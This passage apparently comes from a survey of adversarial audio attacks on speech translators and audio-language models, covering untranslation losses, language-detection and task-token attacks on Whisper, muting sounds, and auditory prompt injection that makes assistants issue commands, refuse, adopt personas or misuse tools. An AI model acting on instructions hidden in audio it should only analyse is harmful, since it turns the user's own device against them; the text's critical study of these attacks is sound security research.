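The program stores more than a sentence. It keeps the decoder's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step. Let Q be these probabilities at one step when the token specifies the source language, and P the probabilities when it specifies the target language. To measure how far P is from Q, Wu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

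KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i)),

where i runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Adding up the divergences for the first T decoding steps gives what the team calls the soft-label loss:

Lₛ = KL(P₁‖Q₁) + KL(P₂‖Q₂) + … + KL(P_T‖Q_T).

An invented example with a tiny vocabulary makes this concrete. An English speaker says "Hello", the listener has asked for French, and the decoder can choose only between "Hello", "Bonjour" and a third entry for everything else. With the token for English, the probabilities are Q = (0.85, 0.05, 0.10). With the token for French, they start at P = (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), so the translator outputs "Bonjour". Natural logarithms give the divergence in units called nats:

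0.20 log(0.20/0.85) + 0.70 log(0.70/0.05) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.29 + 1.85 + 0 = 1.56.

"Bonjour" accounts for the high value, because its probability in P is 14 times its probability in Q. Suppose that after some rounds of changes to the sound, P has moved to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The divergence is then

0.60 log(0.60/0.85) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.05) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.21 + 0.54 + 0 = 0.33.

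"Hello" is now the most probable word, so the decoder writes it, although P still differs from Q. The output switched earlier, when both words had a probability of 0.45 and the divergence was about 0.70. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reproduce the goal exactly.

Earlier attacks on speech recognition often used a hard-label loss, which treats one token as right and all others as wrong. In the example, this loss would be −log P("Hello"). It reaches zero only if the model gives "Hello" a probability of 1, which the model does not do even when it transcribes. If P matched Q perfectly, the hard-label loss would still be 0.16, and the program would keep adjusting the perturbation. Wu and colleagues argue that such certainty is unnatural for the model and therefore hard to produce. Their soft label also retains the plausible alternatives. In one of their examples, the transcript begins with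 "It", but "This" also has a fairly high probability, so a perturbation that makes both more likely is an improvement.

### Why a few words are usually enough

The program could match the whole transcript, but this takes more computing and, according to Wu and colleagues, can make the loss too complicated to minimise. They instead target only the first few tokens. In one example, these were the tokens for "With great power". The model then wrote "comes great responsibility" in English, although the loss did not include those words. Even when the program targeted a single token, an average of 88.53 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

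The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and Wu and colleagues point out that the training data contain few sentences that start in one language and end in another. So after "With great power", the model is likely to continue in English even if the language token specifies French.

Research on text translation supports the explanation. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a multilingual model on language pairs missing from its training data. When the model should have translated French into German, 29.4 per cent of its outputs were in French, and most of these were near copies of the input. The model gave the first French token a low probability but later ones relatively high probabilities. A French sentence could therefore end up scoring higher than the German one if the decoder kept it among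 the candidates for long enough. When the decoder kept 20 candidates instead of five, the share of French outputs rose to 45.5 per cent.

*Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) similarly notes that once a model begins to copy its input, it is very likely to continue, a finding it credits to *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* by Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018). In all this work, the main obstacle to source-language output is the first token, which the untranslation attack changes.

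A more direct test used Llama3-8B, a language model that writes text. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, located the token at which the model first switched to the wrong language. They replaced that single token with the one chosen by a related model that had multilingual training, then let Llama3-8B continue. The share of responses with every line in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent, averaged over 15 languages. So replacing one token corrected about a third of the responses, and nearly a third still contained the wrong language.

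The contribution of the first words is harder to isolate in the speech translator, because the decoder uses the altered audio features at every step of writing the sentence. The 88.53 per cent for a single targeted token therefore reflects the influence of both that token and the altered audio. One could separate them by giving the decoder clean audio, forcing the first words into the source language and seeing what follows, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a test.

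The first words may also matter less in a well-trained translator. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, fed a text translation model words in a language that did not match the language token. For language pairs missing from the training data, the token lost its effect and the model's internal representations of different languages became mixed up, but the representations stayed separate for pairs the model had trained on. SeamlessM4T presumably trained on many examples of English into French or German, so its language token may still influence the output language even when the first words are in the wrong one.

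The failed attacks are consistent with this. In the half-translated sentence about Tom and Jerry, the attack turned the French "et" into "and", but the rest remained French. Wu and colleagues found such failures more often when the speech began with a proper noun. Names usually stay the same in translation, so the model's training data includes many French sentences that begin with an English name. A name is therefore weak evidence of which language comes next, and the language token can determine the language of the words that follow.

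Targeting more tokens helps here because the goal then extends beyond the name. But in the team's tests, success rates levelled off or even fell once the program had too many steps to match.

### Weakening the language token

To deal with sentences that return to the target language, Wu and colleagues added what they call a distraction loss. It measures how much attention the decoder gives to the language token. A transformer computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these computations is known as a head. If wₕ,ₜ is the weight that head h assigns to the language token at step t, the loss is

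L_d = −Σₜ Σₕ log(1 − wₕ,ₜ).

In the team's illustration, the language token has a weight of 0.15, which adds −log(0.85), or about 0.16, to the loss. A weight of 0.05 would add about 0.05, and a weight of 0.90 would add about 2.3, so the loss grows steeply when a head relies almost entirely on the language token. The program changes the sound to lower the loss, which makes the decoder rely more on the other tokens, which by then include words in the source language.

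Sound can change how much attention the decoder gives to a fixed symbol because the decoder adds audio information to its tokens as it runs. The decoder is a stack of blocks, each of which first computes attention between the tokens and then brings in information from the audio. When the first block computes this attention, the tokens do not yet contain any audio information, so the sound cannot affect the result. By the second block they do, and Wu and colleagues apply the loss there.

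This design cannot fully remove the language token's influence. The first block has already passed information about the requested language to the other positions, and lowering the weight in the second block doesn't undo that. The later blocks also compute their own attention weights, which the loss does not include.

The program adds both losses to two further terms, one that favours a small perturbation and one that favours a perturbation close to the starting sound. After each round of adjustment, a separate classifier identifies the language of the model's output, and the program stops once the result is the source language.

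Wu and colleagues tested how much the two new losses contribute by running the attack with and without them on 500 recordings from each dataset. The average success rate was 90.79 per cent without the new losses, presumably using the older hard-label loss instead, and 93.53 per cent with both. The new losses reduced failures by about 30 per cent, and the success rate rose at least slightly on every dataset. But because more than nine in ten attacks worked without them, most of the attack's success comes from the choice of goal, and an attacker who knew only the older method could probably have come close to the same results.

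### Results on prepared recordings

In their main test, Wu and colleagues attacked two models, Seamless Expressive and the second version of SeamlessM4T. They computed a separate perturbation for each recording, using 200 recordings from each of six sets of English speech. The average success rate was 95.75 per cent for Seamless Expressive and 93.33 per cent for SeamlessM4T.

| Source of the recordings | SeamlessM4T v2 (%) | Seamless Expressive (%) |
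|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 86 | 95.5 |
| TIMIT (sentences read in a controlled setting) | 89 | 89 |
| Europarl-ST (European Parliament) | 100 | 99.5 |
| MuST-C (TED talks) | 90.5 | 97 |
| LibriSpeech, "clean" part (audiobooks) | 98.5 | 96 |
| LibriSpeech, "other" part (audiobooks) | 96 | 97.5 |

With 200 recordings, a rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so many of these differences may be due to chance. The gap between Common Voice and Europarl-ST for SeamlessM4T is too large for that. Wu and colleagues checked the recordings by hand and found that the lower rates were mainly due to poor transcripts. When the model can't transcribe the speech clearly, its transcript gives the attack program an unclear target, which is harder to reach. This explanation fits Common Voice, where recording quality varies greatly, but it fits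 TIMIT less obviously because those recordings were made under controlled conditions. If this explanation is right, the attack works best on speech that the model transcribes well, which is also where users have most reason to trust the translation.

The test uses the language classifier both to stop the search and to determine whether the attack succeeded. A search can run for hundreds of rounds, and one mistaken label ends it as a success, so the success rates could be somewhat too high.

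BLEU scores, which do not depend on the classifier, suggest that this did not distort the results much. Wu and colleagues could compute them for the TED talks, which had reference translations. The attack reduced the score from 24.2 to 5.11 for SeamlessM4T and from 39.165 to 5.4 for Seamless Expressive. BLEU cannot distinguish an English sentence from a very poor German one, but scores this low rule out most outputs still being good German translations. The paper does not explain why Seamless Expressive scored so much higher before the attack.

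Wu and colleagues also attacked SeamlessM4T in all 12 directions between English, French, German and Spanish, using 200 Common Voice recordings for each. Success rates ranged from 72.5 per cent for Spanish into English to 86 per cent for English into German, and averaged 80.79 per cent, although the paper's text gives 80.19. The source language affected the rate more than the target language did. The average was 85 per cent for English speech, 84 for French, 80 for German and 74 for Spanish, whereas changing the target language for a given source language moved the rate by at most 4.5 points. The team attributes the lower rates for Spanish to weaker recognition of Spanish speech.

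The attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time from French into English, the direction of "Vous avez très bien fait", so it does not just exploit the general drift into English. English was the hardest target for each of the other three source languages, though only by small margins.

### What the budget of 0.001 leaves out

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 87.5 per cent at a perturbation budget of only 0.001. The algorithm in the paper limits something different from what this budget suggests. A reader would take the budget to mean that the attacker adds a sound with at most one thousandth of the maximum amplitude, which would be very hard to hear under normal speech.

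With the usual kind of budget, no sample of the perturbation δ may exceed ε. The program of Wu and colleagues begins with an existing sound, δ⁰, and limits how far the perturbation may move away from it:

|δᵢ − δ⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

By default, δ⁰ is background music with an amplitude of 0.1. Where the music reaches this amplitude, a budget of 0.001 allows the added sound to lie between 0.099 and 0.101. The listener therefore hears music under the speech, with an amplitude 100 times the budget. The loss term that favours a small perturbation cannot make the music much quieter, because the program may reduce it by no more than 0.001 at any point.

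The team kept its other settings the same when it varied the budget, so the 87.5 per cent figure apparently includes the music, if the program matched the published algorithm. The abstract also does not name the dataset. On Common Voice, the default, SeamlessM4T reached only 86 per cent in the main test with a budget ten times as large. The 87.5 per cent may therefore be an average over several datasets or come from one that is easier to attack.

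The attack could still do harm. Many videos have background music, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect it. But the music then goes unnoticed because it seems ordinary, and the budget doesn't measure how ordinary a sound seems. Liu and colleagues present a quiet perturbation and specially generated music as two separate attacks, which makes it much clearer what a listener would hear.

The music itself may disturb the model, even without any computed changes. Wu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to add the same music, unaltered, to the same recordings. They found that the success rate rose with the budget up to about 0.01 and then stabilised, so the computed changes clearly contribute, but how much of the 87.5 per cent is due to them is unknown.

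A small listening test gives some idea of how the attack affects sound quality. Wu and colleagues recruited 30 English speakers aged 20 to 35, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each heard five original and five perturbed recordings, never both versions of the same one, and rated their quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The originals averaged 3.62 and the perturbed recordings 3.18.

The team considers this difference acceptable. Listeners evidently found the perturbed recordings somewhat worse but still fair. But they were rating quality, and nobody asked whether they had heard anything unusual or suspected manipulation. The result is evidence that people would tolerate the sound, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice it.

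### One sound for many sentences

Each of these perturbations works only on the recording it was computed for. Following earlier research on speech recognition, Wu and colleagues first looked for a universal attack, a sound that they could lay over any speech. Every attempt failed, which they attribute to the greater robustness of current models and the variety of possible speech. The experiment was preliminary, so a more thorough search might still find such a sound.

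They then placed the perturbation after the speech, which worked. One likely reason is that a sound at the end doesn't overlap with the speech, so the last second of the audio is always the same, whatever the speaker has said.

A sound at the end of a recording can change the first word of the translation because a transformer encoder processes the complete recording before the decoder writes anything. The decoder can then use features from any part of the recording at every step, including the final second when it generates "Hello" or "Bonjour". In older recurrent networks, which process audio in order, a perturbation affected only the moment at which it occurred and what came after. *GhostPrefix* (2026) relies on the same property of transformers to attack speech recognition, with a universal sound placed before the speech.

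The program uses the same two losses as before, and the perturbation lasts one second by default. Wu and colleagues computed one perturbation from each of four collections of English speech and another from all four together, then tested each perturbation on every collection. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Sound computed from | Common Voice 16.1 | Common Voice 17.0 | TIMIT | MuST-C |
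|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 16.1 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Common Voice 17.0 | 75.4 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| TIMIT | 15.0 | 15.0 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| MuST-C | 6.4 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 79.4 |
| All four | 75.8 | 73.4 | 89.6 | 77.8 |

The team's headline figure of 79.15 per cent is the average of the bottom row, where the sound was tested on the same four kinds of recording that the program had used to compute it. The two Common Voice rows better indicate how well the attack works on unfamiliar kinds of speech. Sounds computed from Common Voice recordings worked on 70 to 77 per cent of the sentences from TIMIT and the TED talks.

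The attack mostly failed in the opposite direction. The sound from TIMIT worked on 15 per cent of the Common Voice recordings, and the one from the TED talks in MuST-C worked on about 5 or 6 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the clean, controlled recordings in TIMIT and MuST-C, compared with the varied and often noisy ones in Common Voice. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since Common Voice 17.0 has only slightly more recordings than TIMIT (1,877 against 1,680).

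Clean recordings cannot be the full explanation either. The TIMIT sound worked on 69.2 per cent of the TED recordings, but the TED sound worked on only 12.8 per cent of the TIMIT recordings. The program may have fitted the TED sound to long sentences, since the TED recordings average 17 words and those in the other three collections average between 9 and 10. Whatever the cause, an attacker who has tested a sound on one kind of speech cannot assume that it will work on another.

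It is also unclear which recordings the team used for testing. The paper describes setting aside a tenth of the data, which for TIMIT would be 168 recordings, but no whole number out of 168 gives the reported 77.8 per cent. All the rates in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test recordings for each collection. If some of these were also used to compute the sound, the rates for speech from the same collection would be too high. The results across different collections would not have this problem, so they are more reliable.

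Longer sounds work much better, up to about one second. Wu and colleagues computed perturbations of different durations from Common Voice 17.0 and tested them on version 16.1. The success rate was 17.13 per cent for half a second, 63.42 per cent for three-quarters of a second and 76.49 per cent for a full second. Another half second added less than three percentage points. The length of the victim's sentence made little difference as long as it had more than three words. Results for shorter sentences were less consistent, probably because the datasets contain few of them. Brief replies such as "Yes, please" are common in conversation, so the rates for complete sentences may not apply to every turn.

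An appended sound plays after the speech ends, so the speech neither interferes with it nor masks it. The program begins with random noise at an amplitude of 0.1 and may change each sample by up to 0.3, which is 30 times the default limit for prepared recordings. Anyone nearby would hear a second of noise after the speaker had finished. The team measured the rates in the table by joining audio files on a computer, and the attack was considerably less successful when they played the sound through a phone in a meeting room.

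Wu and colleagues computed every universal sound from English speech only. Their results for 12 language directions come from the attack on individual recordings, where the program can adapt the perturbation to each sentence. They give no results for a universal sound that keeps French speech in French, or for one computed with German as the requested language and then used when the listener has chosen Spanish. An attacker who did not know the languages in advance might therefore need several sounds and a way to choose the right one.

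## Attacks on language detection, task settings and spoken instructions

The untranslation attack makes the decoder write in the source language without changing the translator's settings, but an attacker can also target those settings. Before a speech model writes its first word, the software must determine the speaker's language and the model's task. Whisper's software passes both to the model as special tokens. Large audio-language models, which developers increasingly use for translation, take an instruction in ordinary words, and a sound may interfere with that instruction.

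Most of the detailed evidence concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Olivier and Raj attacked its language detection that year, and Raina and Gales attacked its task setting in 2024. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since turned to audio-language models, but few of their experiments involve translation.

### Misleading the language detector

Whisper's language detector is a classifier that assigns a probability to each language the model covers. The software then puts the token for the most probable language at the start of the decoder's sequence, where it can affect every word of the transcript.

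To make the detector choose Serbian, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

−log P(Serbian | x + δ).

Suppose the detector gives an Armenian recording a 0.001 probability of being Serbian, which makes the loss about 6.9. If the perturbation raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7, and no other language can be more probable. The attacker only has to change one choice from a short list, whereas an attack on the transcript has to control a sequence of words. Olivier and Raj needed 30 rounds of adjustment per recording for this attack. They used 200 rounds to make Whisper transcribe incorrectly and up to 2,000 to make it output a sentence they had chosen.

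The perturbation was 45 decibels weaker than the speech, with an overall amplitude about 1/178 as large. Olivier and Raj tested the medium-sized Whisper model on 100 recordings in each of seven languages and measured the word error rate. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100 per cent. It did so for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data. The attack could raise it to 75 per cent or higher for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. Italian and English, the best-represented languages in the test, were less affected, but their error rates still rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. As expected, the attack had no effect when both the speech and the target language were English.

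The difference between languages could be because the detector is harder to mislead when it was trained on a lot of speech in that language, or because the decoder is better at ignoring a wrong language token when it can recognise the words anyway. Word error rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Olivier and Raj do not report how often the detector actually chose the wrong language. The choice of false language also mattered. Serbian did the most damage to most languages, but not to Danish or Indonesian.

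Olivier and Raj then looked for one perturbation that would work on any recording. They minimised the average loss over 70 sentences, ten from each language, with Serbian as the target language. (The paper prints this objective as a maximisation, which makes sense only if the label is the true language.) They went through the sentences 2,000 times, adjusting the perturbation once per sentence, for 140,000 adjustments in all. The resulting 30-second sound was about 40 decibels weaker than the speech. On new sentences, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points for every language.

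Wu and colleagues later failed to find a sound that could be laid over any speech to stop SeamlessM4T from translating. The two experiments used different models, but their different goals may also explain the different outcomes. The language-confusion attack can use the same false label for every recording, while the untranslation attack needs different words for each one. The universal language-confusion attack was weaker than the version computed for individual recordings. Its test sentences came from the same seven languages as the sentences used to compute it, so it is unclear whether it would work on other languages.

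Olivier and Raj added the perturbations to digital files and measured only transcripts, so the effect on translation has to be inferred. In a cascaded system, the text translation model would receive the damaged transcript, often a nonsensical mixture of two languages, and could hardly repair it. If Whisper itself translates into English, the damage might be smaller, because the false token mislabels only the spoken language and the task token still sets the output to English.

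The attack also depends on automatic language detection, which the software doesn't need if the user selects French by hand. Microsoft and Google both offer automatic detection in their translators, which saves users from choosing a language for every speaker. Results for Whisper are a poor guide to how well their detectors would resist an attack.

### Turning transcription into translation

Raina and Gales left the language token alone and tried to override the task token. Their program first sets Whisper to translate and stores its English output for each recording. It then sets Whisper to transcribe and looks for a short sound that makes the stored translation as probable as possible. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the sound a that maximises

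P(y₁ | a ⊕ x₁, transcribe) × P(y₂ | a ⊕ x₂, transcribe) × …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the recordings, y₁, y₂ and so on are Whisper's own translations of them, and ⊕ means that the sound comes before the speech. No sample of a may exceed the limit ε. For "Vous avez très bien fait", the goal would be "You did very well", although the task token still specifies transcription. As in the untranslation attack, the model supplies the goal itself.

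Raina and Gales used the medium-sized Whisper model because the smaller ones translate too poorly for the switch to be very useful. They computed the sound from one part of the French recordings in FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read in 102 languages, and tested it on another part. The table compares three strengths of attack with Whisper's normal behaviour. All outputs are scored against English reference translations.

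| Whisper's setting | Maximum amplitude | Length of sound (seconds) | Average probability of English (%) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | – | – | 0.0 | 0.42 | 14.9 |
| Transcribe, weak attack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 42.9 | 8.63 | 16.5 |
| Transcribe, medium attack | 0.2 | 0.64 | 62.4 | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| Transcribe, strong attack | 2.0 | 5.12 | 98.2 | 17.5 | 47.4 |
| Translate, no attack | – | – | 100 | 17.4 | 51.0 |

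The probability of English comes from LangDetect, a program that identifies the language of a text. For almost every recording, this probability was close to either zero or 100 per cent. The 42.9 per cent for the weak attack therefore means about 43 in 100 recordings switched to English and the rest stayed in French. A stronger attack switched more recordings rather than making each output slightly more English.

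Part of this all-or-nothing pattern may come from the measurement, because a language identifier normally gives a sentence written in one language a probability near zero or 100 per cent, whatever happened inside the translation model. The pattern still suggests that few outputs mixed French and English evenly. This is consistent with the first words of a sentence strongly influencing the rest, although Wu and colleagues found some half-translated outputs.

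Raina and Gales conclude that Whisper behaves as if in translation mode when the attack succeeds and as if in transcription mode when it fails. Their scores only partly support this. If the weak attack had turned 42.9 per cent of the outputs into normal translations and left the rest unchanged, the average COMET score should have been about 30. It was 16.5, barely higher than without an attack. The expected and reported scores are closer for the medium attack (about 37 and 32.9) and the strong one (about 50 and 47.4). Either the weak attack produced poor translations, or it damaged the transcripts that stayed in French, or the sentences that switched were unusual to begin with. The word error rate, by contrast, is close to what a clean switch would produce (91.5 per cent for the weak attack, against an expected 89). Raina and Gales do not explain the discrepancy between the two measures.

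#### Weaker translations from other languages

With the strong setting, the attack also produced English from German, Russian and Korean speech almost every time, but the translations were much worse than Whisper's normal ones. The last two columns show the number of differences per 100 words between the output under attack and Whisper's normal translation of the same recording.

| Speech | Average probability of English (%) | COMET, normal translation | COMET, under attack | Words that differ | Of these, inserted words |
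|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| German | 95.5 | 45.0 | 23.8 | 51.3 | 18.9 |
| Russian | 95.4 | 40.6 | 16.8 | 55.9 | 32.7 |
| Korean | 98.1 | 34.9 | 18.4 | 64.1 | 31.7 |

Raina and Gales attribute much of the loss to inserted words. The model can treat the attack sound as meaningful and write a phrase that nobody said, such as "however, it is clear that" in the Russian translations. This explanation fits Russian well, but German less so. Insertions account for about three-quarters of the increase over French in Russian but only about 40 per cent in German, where the attack also caused Whisper to drop or replace many more words. Output that looks English is therefore weak evidence that the task has switched cleanly.

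#### How loud the strong attack could be

The strong attack's results depend on a limit that hardly restricts the sound. Raina and Gales do not state the scale of their waveform, but it presumably runs from −1 to 1, as in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They cannot have used the other common scale, whole numbers up to about 32,768, because a maximum of 0.02 would be a tiny fraction of its smallest step and the weak attack would be silent. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, also chose 0.02 because it kept their sound quieter than typical speech, which makes sense only on the smaller scale.

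On an amplitude scale from −1 to 1, the limit is 0.02 for the weak attack, 0.2 for the medium attack and 2 for the strong attack. An experimenter can feed values outside this scale directly to the model, but an ordinary audio file cannot store them, and a playback device would cut them off. The paper does not report whether the computed sound actually exceeded 1. If it did, saving it to an ordinary file might weaken the attack. Even if it did not, the strong attack's limit allowed more than five seconds of noise as loud as the format permits, which any listener would notice.

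The 98.2 per cent for French is therefore the result with practically no limit on loudness. The figures for less conspicuous attacks are 42.9 and 62.4 per cent. The strong sound was also eight times as long as each of the other two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of loudness from that of length. German, Russian and Korean were tested only with the strong setting, so the experiment does not show how well a quiet sound would work on them.

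The switch Raina and Gales tested, from transcription to translation, could disrupt a cascaded system that uses Whisper for speech recognition, because the text translation model would receive English where it expected French. A listener waiting for English might not notice any difference, but one waiting for German could get a poor translation or none. Raina and Gales did not test the reverse switch, which would stop Whisper from translating.

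### Silencing the model

In the same year, Raina, Gales and three colleagues developed a muting attack, which makes Whisper output nothing. Whisper marks the end of each text with a special token. They computed a sound that makes this token the most probable first choice, so the decoder stops before writing a word. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, comes before the speech and probably resembles static. It made each of eight Whisper models output nothing for more than 97 per cent of English audiobook recordings. Random noise of the same kind had no such effect.

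The team computed the sound for transcription and then tested it on translation into English. The sound silenced the smallest model for 94.2 to 99.9 per cent of recordings, depending on the language spoken. With the medium-sized model, the rate fell to 10.5 per cent for French, 15.5 for Korean, 21.7 for Russian and 50.7 for German. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack carries over less well to languages further from English, but the low rate for French doesn't fit this explanation. A sound computed for translation might work better.

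To the user, a muted translator looks like one that has lost its connection. It does not output the wrong language, but the user still loses the translation. The attack is also specific to the models it was computed for. Raina and colleagues could compute one sound for several Whisper models together, but they do not expect it to work on other models.

### When the setting is a sentence

An audio-language model combines a speech encoder with a large language model. It usually receives a prompt instead of a task token. Papi and colleagues, for example, gave the language models in their comparison a paragraph that names the source and target languages, asks for an accurate translation and forbids commentary. The language model processes this prompt together with the features or tokens that represent the audio.

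Users can also speak their instructions. *Do What I Say* (2026) gives the example "Translate what the other person said" and describes a collection of spoken prompts for testing such models. The models performed worse with spoken prompts than with typed ones on tasks with written output, but as well or better on tasks with spoken output, including speech-to-speech translation. Informal wording reduced performance across tasks, whether the prompt was typed or spoken.

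Spoken instructions create an ambiguity that a token does not. If a French speaker says "Stop translating", an interpreter should normally translate the sentence, but a voice assistant should obey it. A model trained for both roles has to distinguish speech it should translate from speech it should obey.

Audio-language models sometimes perform the wrong task even when nobody is attacking them. Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) report in *DirectSpeech2LLM* that models trained only to transcribe often continue to transcribe when the prompt asks for a translation. They call this prompt overfitting. The result looks just like an untranslation attack, but it happens because training has tied the audio so closely to one task that the prompt's wording loses its effect.

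Yadav and colleagues reduced the problem by converting speech into representations that closely match those the language model already uses for text, without changing the language model. They trained the system on 960 hours of transcribed English audiobooks, with no examples of translation, but it could also translate almost as well as a cascaded system. This suggests that the failure comes largely from how developers connect audio to the language model.

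The wording of the prompt matters too. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) describes a system that transcribes English and translates it into Italian, German and Chinese. The year before, its developers had found that the system confused transcription and translation less often when the instruction was written in the target language. An instruction in German indicates the target language through both its meaning and its words, which may make the decoder more likely to produce German.

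A conversational model can also respond as an assistant instead of only translating. *UniSS* (2025), which compares speech-to-speech translators, reports that a model given a simple instruction sometimes added phrases such as "Do you need anything else?" to the translation. The researchers had to tell it to output only the translated speech. Papi and colleagues describe Spire, a narrower model that its developers tuned only for speech recognition and translation with tightly defined instructions. An attacker would presumably have fewer tasks besides translation to exploit in such a model, but transcription would still be one of them.

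### Universal and selective attacks on audio-language models

These failures suggest that a computed sound might also override a written prompt. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) tested this on two openly available models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, using a fixed sound that works on recordings it was not computed for. In one experiment with a prompt to translate into French, French made up 80.8 per cent of the output before the attack, and English made up about 96 per cent after it.

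Of these later experiments, this one comes closest to making a translator output the wrong language. Someone who had explicitly asked for French would have received English. However, almost a fifth of the output was not in French even without the attack, so the model was already an unreliable translator. Many models also drift towards English, so using a sound to push the output from English into French would be a harder test.

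The study also tested attacks that mute the models, including with a translation prompt. A selective version of the sound mutes them only if the speaker has a certain characteristic, such as a particular gender or language. The attacker has to compute this sound so that it produces no output for one group of recordings and normal output for the other.

One of these sounds was meant to silence the model on English speech but not on French. It completely silenced the model for 85.4 per cent of English recordings and cut the average English transcript from 22.3 words to 3.4. It silenced none of the French recordings, and their word error rate rose only from 10.3 to 12.6 per cent. The attack separated English from Mandarin even more successfully, which the study attributes to the greater difference between the two languages.

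A selective attack would be hard to diagnose in a conversation between two people, because the device would keep working for one of them. However, the study tested selective attacks only on transcription, so it is unknown whether they would work as well on translation.

### Sound as a hidden instruction

The 2026 studies mostly attack audio-language models used as assistants. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* describes computed noises that made Qwen2-Audio output commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". When the noises were fed to the model as digital files, with no speech and an empty prompt, all ten attempts succeeded for every command and setting tested. The paper does not test translation. A second attack, which used noise to disturb transcription, occasionally changed the language. The prompt asked for a transcript in English only,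 but for a recording of the single word "Lectures", the model wrote Mandarin characters followed by "tour is not easy". The attack was designed to cause any kind of error, so this is only anecdotal evidence of wrong-language output.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extensive account of how sound can displace a user's instruction. In its scenario, the user gives an assistant a recording and asks a question about it. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change the question. This is an auditory prompt injection, in which material that the model should only analyse controls what it does.

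Chen and colleagues compute a perturbation that makes the model start its answer with a chosen sentence. The model may then act on that sentence as though the user had requested it. For instance, a response that begins with "OK, search for" can lead an assistant to search the web. Mixing a spoken command into the recording would be simpler, but people would hear it, and some models do not follow spoken commands.

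The program computes the sound using 100 different user instructions so that it will also work with unfamiliar ones, then tests it on another 100. It also measures how much attention the model gives to the altered audio and penalises any value below a set minimum. Wu and colleagues instead used attention to weaken the language token, but both methods reduce the influence of the user's setting. Training on many instructions raised the success rate more than the attention penalty did. On one model, sounds computed for a single instruction worked with unfamiliar ones in 18 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the attack's goal. With many instructions, the rate was above 77 per cent, and the attention penalty added between 1 and 14 percentage points.

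Chen and colleagues tested attacks meant to cause six kinds of misbehaviour in 13 models, with average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent. The models claimed to hear nothing, refused requests, spread false information, delivered dangerous links, adopted a different persona or misused tools such as email. None of these categories is about translation, but the first two would leave the user of a translator without a translation.

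In the experiment, the attacker prepares one complete recording, typically 15 seconds long, and the user's instruction varies. In live translation, the instruction hardly changes, which makes the attack easier, but the attacker cannot predict the speech, which makes it harder. The success rates therefore can't simply be carried over to live translation. A longer recording also weakens the attack. When the altered passage lasted 15 seconds, the success rate for one model fell from 97 per cent in a one-minute recording to 58 per cent in a ten-minute one. Doubling the length of the altered passage raised it to 89 per cent.

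The attack also worked on some commercial services. Chen and colleagues computed sounds on openly available models and sent the successful ones to related voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI company. On two agents, average success rates ranged from 52 to 98 per cent, depending on the misbehaviour. On a third, which used the same audio encoder as the attacker's model but a different and larger language model, they ranged from 14 to 65 per cent. A translator built on an openly available model could face a similar risk, because an attacker could prepare the sound on the public version. However, the team tested the agents as assistants, and neither study from 2026 measures whether an injected instruction can make a translator keep its output in the source language.

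## Making the translator say a sentence the attacker chose

In Liu and colleagues' chosen-meaning attack, the translator still outputs fluent English, but "Vous avez très bien fait" becomes "Are you insane?" The attacker has to provide the target sentence, whereas in the untranslation attack the model can derive it from the recording. The decoder must then produce every word of that sentence, although nothing in the speech makes those words likely.

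### One meaning in several languages

The attacker writes a target sentence, and a program translates it into each language that the calculation will include. The speech encoder processes the altered recording once. The decoder then runs once per language, each time with a different target-language token, and the program adds up how improbable the target words are:

L(δ) = Σₗ Σₘ −log P(yₗ,ₘ | h, l, earlier tokens).

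Here h stands for the audio features of the altered recording, and yₗ,ₘ is the m-th token of the target sentence in language l. Each term is the hard-label (cross-entropy) loss for one token.

Suppose each word is one token and the model gives "Are", "you" and "insane" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The English part of the loss is then 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.21. If the program raises the probability of "insane" to 0.6, the sum falls to 1.42. The loss also includes terms for the sentence in French and every other language.

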